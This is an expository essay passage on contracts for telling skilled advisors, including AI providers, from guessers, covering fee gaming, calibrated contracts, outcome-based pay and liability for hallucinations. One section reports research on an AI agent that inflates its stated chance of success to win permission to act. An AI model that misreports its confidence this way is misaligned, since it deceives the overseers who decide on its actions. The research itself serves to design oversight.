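An unskilled imitator has a 74 percent chance of matching the record of a skilled manager who beats the market by 3 percent a year for ten years. On average, the imitator also collects at least 74 percent of the manager's fees.

The entrance test in the previous section uses the same arithmetic, but there the guesser risks its own money, while Oz risks his investors' money and keeps part of the winnings.

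### Why a deposit fails in finance but may work elsewhere

The obvious remedy is to make the manager risk his own money too. Foster and Young consider a deposit that he forfeits if the fund does badly. Suppose he must deposit $10 million for ten years. A skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 3 percent a year could instead invest that money himself and earn $3.4 million more than he would in the benchmark, so he signs only if he expects more than $3.4 million in fees.

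The imitator has a 74.4 percent chance of earning the fees and a 25.6 percent chance of losing the deposit. He breaks even when 0.744 × fees = 0.256 × $10 million, which again gives fees of $3.4 million. The two thresholds are the same for any deposit and any record, so terms that keep out imitators who care only about their average profit also keep out every skilled manager.

Other remedies do no better. If investors pay only after ten years, the imitator still has a 74 percent chance of lasting that long. A manager who is required to hold part of the fund can easily evade the rule by placing offsetting bets elsewhere. Foster and Young (2010) conclude in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that postponed bonuses and clawbacks don't solve the problem unless investors can also see what the manager holds.

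These results are about fund managers, and the argument against deposits works only because a skilled manager can use his skill to multiply the deposit. The same is true of an AI system that picks investments. But a sepsis model's skill at detecting sepsis doesn't help its provider earn a higher return on $10 million. A deposit costs the provider ordinary interest, the same as it would cost a guesser, but the guesser is much more likely to forfeit the deposit. So outside finance, a large enough deposit can separate skilled providers from guessers.

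### Advice that is almost always right

An advisor can do what Oz did without trading derivatives. Suppose a company asks an AI advisor to check its supplier contracts for a clause that could cost it $1 million, and one contract in 200 contains the clause. An advisor that reads nothing and always answers "no" is right 99.5 percent of the time and has a 61 percent chance of getting through 100 contracts without a mistake.

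The company pays the advisor $1,000 per contract. If the advisor had to cover the full damage from any clause it missed, the idle advisor would expect to lose $4,000 on each contract and would decline. With liability capped at $100,000, it expects to pay $500 per contract in damages and make a $500 profit. The cap has to be above $200,000 to deter it.

A competent advisor that misses one clause in 20 would expect to pay only $250 per contract even with no cap. The high cap therefore costs it little on average, though a single claim might bankrupt a small provider.

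If the company can't get a high enough cap, it can test the advisor on old contracts, half of which contain the clause. An advisor that always says "no" will get half of them wrong. This way the company can see how the advisor handles the rare cases without waiting for one to turn up.

### Chassang's calibrated contracts

Chassang (2011), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, starts with an ideal contract in which the advisor receives a fixed share, say 20 percent, of whatever the principal gains each period by following the advice instead of acting alone. If the advice makes her worse off, the advisor pays her 20 percent of the loss. Chassang shows that this contract guarantees her a minimum share of the best achievable surplus, but limited liability rules it out because an advisor without money can't pay its part of the losses.

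His solution never charges the advisor. It adjusts the payments and how much of the principal's business follows the advice, so that over time the advisor earns about what it would have under the ideal contract.

A simple rule of this kind uses two running totals. The *overpayment* is what the advisor has received so far, minus 20 percent of the net gains from the advice she followed. The *missed gain* is what she would have gained by following the rest of the advice, and she resets it to zero if it turns negative. While the overpayment is zero or less, she follows all the advice and pays 20 percent of any gain. When the overpayment is positive, she pays nothing and follows only this fraction of the advice:

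0.2 × missed gain / (0.2 × missed gain + overpayment)

Here is an example in which the advice is wrong once.

| Period | Fraction followed | Gain if she had followed it all | Payment | Overpayment afterwards | Missed gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | −100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 50% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 150 |
| 5 | 75% | 100 | 0 | −5 | 175 |
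| 6 | 100% | 100 | 20 | −5 | 175 |

After the loss in period 2, the advisor owes 20 that it can't pay. The principal stops following the advice, then gradually resumes as the advice proves right. The advisor earns nothing more until it has worked off its debt.

Suppose following the advice can never gain or lose more than *d* in one period. Under this rule, after *N* periods the principal has gained at least 80 percent of what following all the advice would have gained her, minus *d*√*N*. If *d* is $100 and she makes 10,000 decisions, one per period, the deduction is $10,000, or $1 per decision. With only 100 decisions, it is $10 per decision. In Chassang's own bound, the shortfall per period compared with the ideal contract also shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. That bound holds even if the future is nothing like the past.

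An uninformed advisor will still sign, because it can't lose anything, so the basic contract doesn't separate competent advisors from incompetent ones. But whatever the advisor says, the principal's total loss under the simple rule, including her payments, is at most *d*√*N*. Chassang also describes a version of the contract with penalties that lead uninformed advisors to decline it.

Chassang's result doesn't contradict Foster and Young's. He explains that skilled managers in their model can save early income and invest it at the same high returns they earn for clients, so they are unwilling to give up money early on to prove themselves. His own model rules out private saving and assumes that the advisor is patient.

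Chassang proved his result for investment managers. To apply it to an AI provider, the principal must know what the advice would have earned when she didn't follow it. This is easy with share prices but harder in a hospital, where nobody knows what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. The bound also doesn't help with rare disasters, because it grows with the largest possible loss. For the supplier contracts, *d* is $1 million, so the deduction over 10,000 contracts would be $100 million.

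### Paying by the token

So far, we have assumed that the provider has one model, which is either good or bad. In practice, a provider often has several models, and the customer can't see which one wrote the answer. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that payment per token rewards the provider for long answers and needless reasoning. A 5,000-token answer earns ten times as much as a 500-token one, even when the shorter answer would be enough. The provider can also switch to a cheaper model without telling the customer or lowering the price.

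It isn't clear how often this happens. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) reported that no one had yet officially acknowledged deliberate misreporting of models. But an investigation of auditing methods, cited in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), concluded that it is difficult to detect a substitution from the answers alone.

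Paying a provider for performance can remove its incentive to substitute a cheap model for a strong one. Suppose a customer pays only for correct answers. The strong model costs the provider 5 cents per answer and is right 80 percent of the time, while the cheap one costs 1 cent and is right 50 percent of the time. Using the strong model costs 4 cents more and raises the chance of payment by 30 percentage points, so the customer has to pay at least 4/0.3 = 13.3 cents per correct answer to make it worthwhile. At that price, she expects to pay $2.13 for 20 answers, although the provider spends only $1.00.

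She can do better by grading the answers as a batch. Suppose she pays $1.40 if at least 14 of the 20 are right, and nothing otherwise. The strong model reaches 14 about 91 percent of the time, so she expects to pay $1.28. The cheap model reaches 14 only 6 percent of the time, so the provider would lose money by using it. Using the cheap model for even one answer would save the provider 4 cents but reduce the expected payment by slightly more.

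Paying a provider only when its answers score above a pass mark is much like running a statistical test of whether a weaker model wrote them. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, develop this connection and design contracts that work even if the customer is unsure of the provider's costs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes these contracts as tests against several alternatives at once. The 2024 contracts are limited by their use of benchmark data, since real customers ask a much wider range of questions.

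### Checking some answers more closely

Grading an answer can cost more than the answer itself, especially if a person has to do it. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues therefore study contracts in which the customer starts with a cheap check and pays for a better one only if the first check gives certain results.

One test of this used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with graded answers from many models. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o, all old models now. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The best contract paid 3 cents for each long answer without checking it further. It sent short answers for comparison and paid 47 cents for each one that won. These payments led the provider to choose GPT-4o and left the customer 14 percent better off than the best contract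 without selective checking. The 14 percent figure assumes that each answer that beats GPT-4 Turbo's is worth $2.

In a second experiment, on software bugs, the customer's best choice of when to run further tests depended on their price. When they were cheap, she did best to run them after the code had passed all the initial tests. At a higher price, she did better to run them after the code had failed all the initial tests, and when they were very expensive, she did best to skip them.

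Random checks are cheaper still. If the customer checks one answer in ten and pays ten times as much when it passes, the provider expects the same income and the customer saves 90 percent of the cost of checking. In theory, she can always save more by checking less often and paying more for a pass, so there is no best contract. In practice, few providers would accept a one-in-a-million chance of being paid, and few customers could afford to pay a million times the price. Saig and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if a check can only reduce the payment. For example, a customer might agree a normal price for code and deduct money if a random inspection finds bugs.

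### What it takes to get the better model

Sreenivas and Larson asked what share of an answer's value the provider must receive before it switches to a better model. They measured how accuracy rises with token count for small open-weight models, on school competition mathematics and a broad set of exam questions. Then they calculated which model and token count would earn the provider the most.

In one pair from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, the larger model cost four times as much per token. On the mathematics problems, the provider should switch to the larger model at a share of about 37 percent. According to the fitted curves, accuracy would rise from about 47 to 70 percent at that point. A simulated provider that learned by trial and error switched at 41 percent. For two versions of DeepSeek R1, the calculated share for switching was 73 percent.

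Some pairs had no such threshold. A small DeepSeek model was much better at mathematics than the smallest Llama model, but it used nearly 1,000 tokens before it got anything right, so the provider would choose the Llama model even if it received the full value of every answer. In another pair, the stronger model was the better choice at every share. Sreenivas and Larson chose the token prices, mostly to make a switch occur. The percentages therefore illustrate how the incentive works and aren't estimates of what a customer should offer.

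These contracts get a provider that has a good model to use it, but they aren't designed to keep out an incompetent provider. Payments never fall below zero, as in the standard model of hidden effort, so a provider that has only a bad model can sign too.

### Payment per resolved task, warranties and insurance

Some companies that sell customer-service agents charge for each request the agent resolves. Suppose the price is $1 per resolved request and every attempt costs the provider 5 cents. An agent that resolves only 10 percent of requests still earns 10 cents per attempt on average, so its provider makes a profit. Paying per resolved request moves the cost of failed attempts to the provider but doesn't keep incompetent providers away.

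A charge for failures can make the bad agent unprofitable. If the provider also pays 15 cents for every request its agent fails to resolve, the bad agent loses about 8 cents per attempt, while one that resolves 60 percent of requests earns 49 cents. The parties still have to agree on what counts as resolved, because a customer who believes a wrong answer and leaves satisfied looks the same as one who got the right answer.

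A warranty can separate competent providers from incompetent ones, but only if it pays out considerably more than the extra price customers pay for it, and only if the provider will be able to pay. Suppose a competent provider's advice fails 2 percent of the time and an incompetent one's fails 20 percent of the time, and customers will pay $50 more for advice with a warranty. If the warranty only refunds the $50, it costs the two providers an average of $1 and $10 per sale, so both will offer it. If it pays $500 per failure, the average costs are $10 and $100, and only the competent provider can offer it at a profit.

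Foster and Young (2007), in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, suggested that fund managers could guarantee that losses will stay below a certain level, as a car manufacturer offers a warranty. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who face copyright claims over material its AI software generates. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, argue that such a promise can also commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. But the promise covers only copyright, so customers can learn little from it about whether the model's advice is good.

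Insurance can undo the separation a warranty achieves. If an insurer covers the $500 warranty for a flat premium of $30, both providers keep $20 of the extra $50, so the incompetent one can profitably offer the warranty too. The insurer then pays out $100 on average for each $30 it collects from that provider. To avoid this loss, the insurer has to test models and charge the providers of bad ones more. A premium of $100 would deter the incompetent provider because it exceeds the extra $50.

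The insurer then takes over the principal's problem, and may be better at solving it because it can spread the cost of a thorough entrance test over many customers. Insurance that the customer buys for herself only shifts the loss, unless the premium depends on which model she uses.

### Liability for hallucinations

Without a special agreement, the law decides who pays. De Chiara and colleagues compare making the developer of an AI system liable with making its user liable. In their model, the user is an expert, such as a doctor choosing between a safe treatment and one that might harm the patient. The AI system recommends one of the two. Its recommendation is correct when the system is working reliably and no better than a coin toss when it is hallucinating. The developer can invest in reliability, but no one else can see how much it spends. The doctor can pay to check the recommendation.

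If the doctor is liable, she has the right incentive to check the AI's advice. Suppose a check costs her $200 and prevents $1,000 of harm on average. If the developer is liable instead, checking protects only her reputation, and if that protection is worth $100 to her, she won't check. But the developer then has a reason to invest in reliability, which it lacks when the doctor pays.

De Chiara and colleagues find that making the user liable is better only if it leads the user to check and the checks matter a great deal. Once the technology is reliable enough without checks, making the developer liable is better. Before then, a somewhat better AI system can do harm, because it may lead users to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. Developer liability can also reduce the use of AI, even though it lets users shift the blame. A doctor, for example, may avoid the system because she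 knows she won't bother to check it and will be embarrassed if it is wrong.

The law is still unsettled. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems, and injured people don't have to prove the producer was at fault. De Chiara and colleagues note that in the United States it is unclear whether the law that shields online platforms from liability for other people's content also covers AI hallucinations.

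Their model is about AI, but it deals with hidden effort, since the developer's starting technology is public and there are no charlatans. Developer liability could still deter incompetent providers, who would face more claims, provided they can afford to pay and victims can trace the harm to the advice. It does much less to deter advice that is merely useless. If an advisor tells a hospital what it would have assumed anyway, there is no harm to sue over, and the provider keeps its fee.

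## Paying for improvement on the decision you would have made anyway

A hospital loses only the fee when an advisor repeats what its doctors already believed, but it loses much more when the advisor makes something up and the doctors act on it. So a principal who can't keep uninformed advisors out can try to make them harmless by paying only for improvement on her default decision.

The results in this section are about experts in general, except for one model of AI oversight. They work best when the principal can see how her default decision would have turned out, and much of the difficulty comes from cases where she can't.

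### Sandroni's "do no harm" contract

Sandroni's *At Least Do No Harm* (2014) shows that a contract can lead informed experts to report honestly and uninformed ones to repeat the principal's existing view. According to Joshua Teitelbaum in Jotwell, the contract pays the expert a fixed fee plus the amount by which his forecast beats the principal's own under the Brier score.

In Teitelbaum's example, the company Alcoa wants to know how likely the tax authority is to disallow a deduction. Suppose Alcoa's own estimate is 50 percent, the fixed fee is zero and Alcoa pays $10,000 times the improvement. This is the squared-error contract described earlier, without the entry fee that kept charlatans out. Since Alcoa no longer minds if charlatans sign, it also doesn't need a gap in the possible odds. The table shows what an advisor would earn for different reports.

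| Report | Payment if disallowed | Payment if allowed | Expected if the true chance is 80% | Expected if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 65% | $1,275 | −$1,725 | $675 | −$225 |
| 80% | $2,100 | −$3,900 | $900 | −$900 |
| 100% | $2,500 | −$7,500 | $500 | −$2,500 |

If the chance is 80 percent, an advisor's best report is 80 percent, which earns it $900 on average. If the chance is 50 percent, the same report loses it $900 on average. An advisor that repeats Alcoa's estimate of 50 percent earns nothing and does no harm.

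An advisor that reports 80 percent makes money on average only if the true chance is above 65 percent, and so closer to 80 than to 50. A cautious advisor with no idea of the odds can't count on that. Picking a report at random doesn't help, although it beat the contract in Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem. If the true chance is 50 percent, any other report loses money on average, and so does any lottery that includes one.

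The result therefore depends on the uninformed advisor judging each report by its worst case. Teitelbaum calls this perhaps the strongest assumption behind the result, though he tends to think it reasonable for a charlatan who knows nothing. The assumption doesn't fit an advisor that is sincerely wrong, which will report its mistaken 80 percent and mislead Alcoa.

Alcoa also has to choose its default forecast carefully, because it pays for any improvement on that default, even one based on a figure anybody could have looked up. A hospital that used 50 percent as its default for sepsis would pay an average of about $2,180 per patient to an advisor that always forecast the average rate of 3.3 percent.

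A risk-averse advisor might move its report towards 50 percent to avoid the $3,900 loss. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, describe a solution that works even if the principal doesn't know the advisor's attitude to risk. She pays in chances of winning a prize, and everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize. In the tax example, Alcoa could offer a 50 percent chance, plus half the improvement in the Brier score. A report of 80 percent then gives a 60.5 percent chance of the prize if the authority disallows the deduction and 30.5 percent if it doesn't. If the advisor knows that the probability of disallowance is 80 percent, an honest report gives it a 54.5 percent chance overall, and it never has to pay anything. But an advisor that just repeats Alcoa's own estimate now gets a 50 percent chance of the prize.

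If a client can't judge advice for himself, paying whenever it changes his decision rewards an uninformed advisor for disagreeing with him. *The Price of Advice* (Eső and Szentes, 2004) found that this seemingly simpler contract earns a consultant the most in some special cases, but in its model the client can judge the advice.

### Letting harmless theories pass

Echenique and Shmaya, in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, apply the same idea to an expert who offers a complete theory of how events will unfold to a principal who already has her own. They prove that there is a test that a true theory is sure to pass, and that a false theory passes only if adopting it would not substantially harm the principal.

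The proof uses a theorem of Lebesgue's on comparing two probability distributions. Roughly, the principal can divide the probability that the expert's theory gave to the actual events by the probability that hers gave them, and update this ratio as events occur. Suppose she thinks it rains on 30 percent of days and the expert says 70 percent, with each day independent of the others. Every rainy day multiplies the ratio by 7/3 and every dry day by 3/7. If seven of the first ten days are rainy, the ratio is about 30 to 1 in the expert's favour.

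In the long run, the ratio can shrink to zero, in which case the expert fails. This has zero probability if his theory is true. The ratio can also settle at some positive number, but then the two theories end up making almost the same forecasts, so it hardly matters which one she uses. Or it can grow without limit, and the expert passes. Her own theory gives this outcome zero probability, so by her reckoning it adds nothing to the expected harm.

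The phrase "by her own reckoning" matters because the expert's theory can be closer to the truth than hers and still lead to a worse decision. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent, the expert says 90 percent, and it rains on 75 percent of days. After 100 days at that rate, the ratio is about 47 to 1 in the expert's favour and rising. Now suppose she is considering a precaution that is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 85 percent. If she relies on his theory, she will take it every day and lose money. Under her own theory, she would have correctly skipped it.

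The test also produces a result only after infinitely many days. If several principals with different starting theories use such tests, some versions lead the group to reject most theories, true or false. But Echenique and Shmaya found other versions under which the group accepts true theories and rejects false ones.

### A job with a grace period

In Olszewski and Peski's model, the principal hires the expert instead of testing him. Each period, the expert makes a forecast, the principal takes the best action according to that forecast, and she then learns what her default action would have earned.

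Suppose an electricity company plans each day's production from a demand forecast. Following an expert's forecast gains $300 over the default plan on a good day and loses $100 on a bad day. The expert could earn $50 a day elsewhere. The company pays him $50 a day, plus 1 percent of the day's gain above $50 or minus 1 percent of any shortfall. He first chooses a grace period during which the company can't dismiss him. After that, it dismisses him for good as soon as the average daily gain to date is $50 or less.

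An informed expert who is right 80 percent of the time gains the company $220 a day on average. He receives $51.70 of this, and the company keeps $168.30. He needs the grace period because he has a 20 percent chance of a bad first day, which would otherwise lose him the job. After ten days, the chance that his average is still too low is less than one in a thousand.

An uninformed expert will take the job too. If he chooses a grace period of 100 days and is wrong every day, he costs the company $14,850 in losses and wages before it dismisses him. Over 10,000 days, that averages about $1.50 a day, and the average approaches zero the longer the company stays in business. If he has a lucky start and then does badly, the company dismisses him before he has used up the gains.

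Olszewski and Peski call a menu of contracts *first best* if the principal does almost as well as she could with either type of expert. If the expert is informed, she earns almost what she would if he told her everything he knew and she paid him only what he could earn elsewhere, and only when his forecasts were worth it. If he is uninformed, she earns almost as much as she would with no expert, whatever happens. They prove that these contracts are first best if neither side discounts the future. The expert's wage never falls below zero, so a cap on his losses makes no difference.

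The company sees only daily forecasts and outcomes, and an ignorant forecaster can always manipulate that kind of record to pass a test. The contract still works because the company judges the expert by how much money he makes it, so it never has to find out whether he knows anything. However, an informed expert must know enough about the future to choose a long enough grace period.

### What impatience and one-way dismissal do to it

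The principal must be infinitely patient for losses in the grace period not to reduce her long-run payoff. Olszewski and Peski prove that if she discounts the future at any fixed rate, no menu of contracts is first best for every small margin.

The reason is easiest to see if the job lasts one day. With a 1 percent share of gains and losses, a reckless expert who loses the company $100 pays only $1 of it. Raising the share to half would make him more careful, but an informed expert would then take half the benefit of his advice.

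If the principal is very patient but still discounts the future a little, it matters whether she can rehire an expert she has dismissed. Olszewski and Peski prove that she can get as close to the first best as she likes if rehiring is possible, but often can't if dismissal is final.

They illustrate this with a job that lasts two periods. The principal gains 6 from following the expert if he is right and loses 12 if he is wrong. The expert could earn 1 per period elsewhere. The first expert knows that period 1 is a coin toss, and that period 2 will be heads if period 1 is heads and another coin toss otherwise. He is therefore useful only in period 2, and only after heads. If dismissal is final, the principal must also employ him in period 1 to have him available in period 2.

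After tails, the principal dismisses the first expert and must pay him almost nothing, because otherwise an ignorant expert could take the money too. To make up for this, she has to pay him about 3 after heads. A second expert, who knows that both periods will be heads, can take the same contract and collect 3 for certain, even though he would have worked for 2. If the principal can hire for a single period, she hires the first expert for period 2 after heads and pays him slightly more than 1.

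This is encouraging for AI advice bought by the query, since the customer can stop buying and resume at any time. But a hospital that has spent a year building a model into its records system is closer to the case where dismissal is final.

### When the advice decides which outcome you see

The tax authority will rule on Alcoa's deduction whatever the advisor says, and the electricity company will learn the day's demand whichever plan it follows. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) points out that in such cases the principal can score a recommendation by what it would have earned her, even if she ignored it. But often she sees only the result of the option she chose.

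Suppose she must choose between option A, which has a 60 percent chance of success, and option B, which has a 10 percent chance. She asks the advisor for both probabilities, picks the option with the higher one, and pays $10,000 times the improvement over a default forecast of 50 percent for that option. If the advisor is honest, she picks A, and its expected payment is 10,000 × 0.1² = $100. If it reports 5 percent for A and the true 10 percent for B, she picks B, and its expected payment is 10,000 × 0.4² = $1,600. She never discovers that the forecast for A was false, because she doesn't try A.

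The advisor gains because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give an extreme example in which the best action has several equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to have a bad one. An expert paid according to the Brier score will always recommend the bad action because he can predict its outcome perfectly.

Decision markets have the same weakness. In these markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, people trade on how well each option would turn out if the principal chose it. She chooses the option with the best price and cancels all trades on the others. A trader who knows more than the market about B can therefore push down the price of A, and he loses nothing by doing so if the principal then chooses B. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm seem to have been the first to point this out, in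 2010.

### Sometimes taking the worse option on purpose

One remedy is for the principal to choose at random, giving every option some chance. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues proved that this restores honesty if she divides each payment by the probability she had given the option she took.

In the example, she could take the option that looks better 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent of the time, multiplying the payment by 20 when she takes the worse-looking one. The multiplier exactly offsets how rarely she does so, so the advisor's expected payment is $100 for an honest forecast of A and $1,600 for one of B, whichever option she favours. The advisor no longer gains anything by steering her towards B. She also learns the probabilities for both options.

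Randomising lowers her overall chance of success from 60 to 57.5 percent. It also makes the payments very large. If she tries B because of the 5 percent rule, the advisor earns $48,000 when B fails and owes $112,000 when it succeeds. Chen and colleagues proved that the scaling is necessary, so she can't pay less in the rare cases. A website choosing between two page layouts could accept randomising, and the payments would be manageable if the stakes were small enough. But a hospital can hardly give one patient in 20 the treatment it believes is worse.

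### An advisor that wants a yes

So far the advisor has cared only about its payment, but it may also want a particular decision. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, and the same report determines whether it gets permission to act. If the agent values permission, it has a reason to exaggerate the chance of success.

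Suppose the principal wants to approve actions with at least a 60 percent chance of success. Under the Brier score, an agent that exaggerates expects to lose the square of the difference between its report and its belief. If approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the same scale, it is willing to exaggerate by up to 20 percentage points. So if the principal approves every report of 60 percent or more, agents that believe their chance of success is only 40 percent will claim 60.

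She can correct for this by setting the bar at 80 percent. Claiming 80 is then only just worthwhile for an agent that believes its chance is 60 percent, and not worthwhile for one that believes 50 percent. Agents with beliefs between 60 and 80 percent all report 80, and those above 80 percent report their true beliefs. She approves exactly the agents she would have approved if she could read their beliefs, although many of the reports are false. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for every strictly proper scoring rule, and that the right bar doesn't depend on how many good and bad agents there are.

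The principal has to know how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy. If approval were worth more than 0.16 in this example, an agent that was 60 percent confident would be willing to claim certainty, and no bar would be high enough to exclude it. The agent also receives its score whether or not it gets permission, so the principal needs a way to find out whether a refused action would have succeeded. This may be possible for software, which she can run in a test environment.

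### Giving the advisor a share of the result

The most direct way to stop an advisor from recommending a worse option to the principal is to make its expected pay higher for the better one. If success is worth $100,000 and the advisor gets 1 percent of the result, it expects $600 from option A and $100 from option B, so it recommends A.

A fixed share gives the advisor no reason to report the probability correctly. To learn the probability too, the principal can sell shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the chosen option succeeds, and the price rises steadily from almost nothing for the first share to $1 for the thousandth. An advisor that recommends A will buy 600 shares, because each further share would cost more than the 60 cents it expects to get back. It pays $180 in total and expects to receive $360. If it recommended B, it would buy 100 shares for $5 and expect $10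 back. It therefore expects to make $180 from A and only $5 from B, and the number of shares it buys shows how likely it thinks success is.

With these prices, an advisor that believes the chance of success is *q* expects a profit of 500*q*² dollars, which rises with *q*. The payment based on the Brier score was 10,000(*q* − 0.5)², which is high when *q* is near either 0 or 1, so it was higher for a likely failure than for a moderately likely success.

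Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any rule that makes an expert recommend the best action and report honestly amounts to giving or selling him shares in the principal's result. They assume that the principal always follows the recommendation and sees only the outcome of the action she takes. The rule can reward the expert for the recommendation and for stating its expected value, but for no other forecast about the outcome. This way, a company could learn what profit to expect from a merger, but not how likely the merger is to bankrupt it. If the company paid extra for accurately forecasting bankruptcy, the expert would have a reason to recommend whichever merger made bankruptcy easiest to predict.

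The principal may not know which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) looks at how to get an expert to supply the shortest list of outcomes that still leads to the right decision. The principal might lose nothing by treating "meets target" and "exceeds target" as one outcome, but choose wrongly if she also combined minor and major failures. Here too, she can't easily tell whether the expert left out something important about an option she didn't take.

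Another drawback of shares is that they reward uninformed advisors too. If the default is a third option that succeeds half the time, an uninformed advisor can recommend it and earn $500 on average from a free 1 percent share. The principal can fix this by charging $500 for the share. The uninformed advisor then earns nothing on average, while one informed about option A earns $100. At a price of $550, the uninformed advisor declines the share, but so does an advisor that has checked all the options and found that the default is best.

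With several experts, the principal must also make sure that none of them can profit from her failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that she can't allow short-selling (betting that a share's price will fall), because an expert who had made such a bet would want her to choose badly. Ordinary prediction markets let people bet against an event, so she can't simply copy their design.

### How large the share should be

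If the advisor already knows the answer and has no other interests, any share of the improvement is enough, even a trillionth. The share has to be larger if the advisor must spend money to find the answer. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how large it should be if the principal has no idea what the experts can learn or what it would cost them. They measure results against her default decision, so the experts share only in the improvement over it.

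Suppose a single expert's research would improve the result by $1 million, and he gets a share *α* of the improvement.

If the research costs the advisor nothing, he does it and keeps *α* million. The principal loses that amount compared with an ideal world where she only has to cover his costs. If the research costs slightly more than *α* million, he doesn't do it, and she loses its entire net benefit, which is almost 1 − *α* million. A larger share increases the first loss and reduces the second. Her worst-case loss is smallest when the two are equal, so she should give him half.

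With *n* experts, the first loss becomes *nα* million because she pays all of them, while the second is still 1 − *α* million if only one of them needs to do research. The two losses are equal when *α* is 1/(*n* + 1), so two experts get a third each, four get a fifth each, and the principal keeps a share equal to each expert's. Her loss compared with the ideal is then at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of what the best research would be worth to her before costs. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment rule guarantees a smaller loss, even if the experts also have to report forecasts.

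That isn't much of a guarantee, since with four experts she could lose 80 percent of the value. She can do better if she knows that there are two experts who can find the same information at the same cost, and that each piece of information is either essential or redundant. The best shares are then 40 and 20 percent, which limits the loss to 60 percent instead of 67. Giving identical experts different shares helps because she can be sure that at least one has a strong incentive to do the research.

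For AI advice, it matters more that research often costs little relative to its value. If the principal knows that the research costs at most 1 percent of its value, she can give a single advisor just 10 percent of the improvement and be guaranteed at least 81 percent of the value. This follows from a bound that Chassang proved for a single expert. Giving an AI provider half the improvement would make sense only if the principal knew nothing about the provider's costs.

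The experts also have to bear their share of any losses, which caps on liability may prevent, and an expert who discovers that the project will probably fail may want to pull out. This isn't a problem if the principal can always walk away without losing anything. With several experts, it may also happen that nobody does any research because each expects the others not to. The guarantee covers only the outcome that is best for the principal.

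### When the reward is keeping the job

Many advisors care less about a share of the result than about being chosen again. A hospital might use one AI model to make decisions while a rival model makes recommendations in the background, and later keep whichever seems better. The hospital sees how the current model's choices turn out, but when the two models disagree, it doesn't see how the rival's recommendations would have turned out.

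*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this problem, with a government and its opposition as the main example. Both sides want only to win the comparison, and one knows everything the other does and more. If they choose at the same time, a test that averages a score over many decisions can identify the better-informed side. If one side sees the other's choice first, no such test works in general. It is hard to make a government and its opposition choose at the same time, but a hospital can do this with its models by hiding each one's answer from the other.

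But the test changes how the current decision-maker behaves, because the choice that wins the comparison may not give the best result. Babichenko proves that when there are two options, no test of this kind can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and the principal could get half by choosing at random.

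## Setting competing advisors against each other

A hospital that runs two models side by side can reward each for outperforming the other, which makes guessing much riskier. An advisor that is guessing alone can choose its report at random in a way that gains on average whatever happens, but no such method protects it against a rival that may know the truth.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether tomorrow's chance of rain is 20 or 80 percent. A lone forecaster who says 50 percent can't be faulted, because the chance of rain averaged over the coin toss is 50 percent. But a second forecaster who knows how the coin landed will say 20 or 80 percent and expect a Brier penalty of 0.16, against 0.25 for the first. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives roughly this explanation for why adding a second expert reverses the impossibility result.

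### A contract that pays for beating a rival

Barreras and Riascos build a contract on this idea. Each advisor receives the amount by which its Brier score beats its rival's, plus a small bonus. Under the squared-error contracts described earlier, a guesser could repeat the fixed forecast it was compared with, but here it is compared with a rival whose forecast it doesn't know.

Suppose Alcoa asks two advisors how likely the tax authority is to disallow its deduction. It subtracts each advisor's squared error from the rival's, multiplies the result by $10,000, and pays the advisor that amount plus $500. An uninformed advisor thinks the chance could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. The table shows what the first advisor expects to be paid if the true chance is 80 percent.

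| First advisor | Rival | First advisor expects |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the chance, reports 80% | Reports 50% | $1,400 |
| Knows the chance, reports 80% | Reports 80% | $500 |
| Guesses 50% | Knows the chance, reports 80% | −$400 |
| Tosses a coin between 20% and 80% | Knows the chance, reports 80% | −$1,300 |
| Guesses 50% | Guesses 50% | $500 |

An informed advisor expects at least $500 whatever its rival reports, because no report has a lower expected error than the truth. An uninformed advisor's safest report is 50 percent, which is at most 30 points from the truth. If its rival is informed, even that report could lose $400 on average, so a cautious uninformed advisor declines. Choosing a report by coin toss would be worse, because squared error penalizes one large miss more than two moderate ones.

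In this example, any bonus below $900 deters the cautious guesser. The formula printed in Barreras and Riascos would set the bonus at $1,800, which is too high because a guesser could report 50 percent and expect at least $900. If both advisors sign, Alcoa pays exactly $1,000 in total, since one advisor's gain on the comparison is the other's loss. If only one signs, Alcoa knows that this advisor is informed and can offer it a contract like Sandroni's instead.

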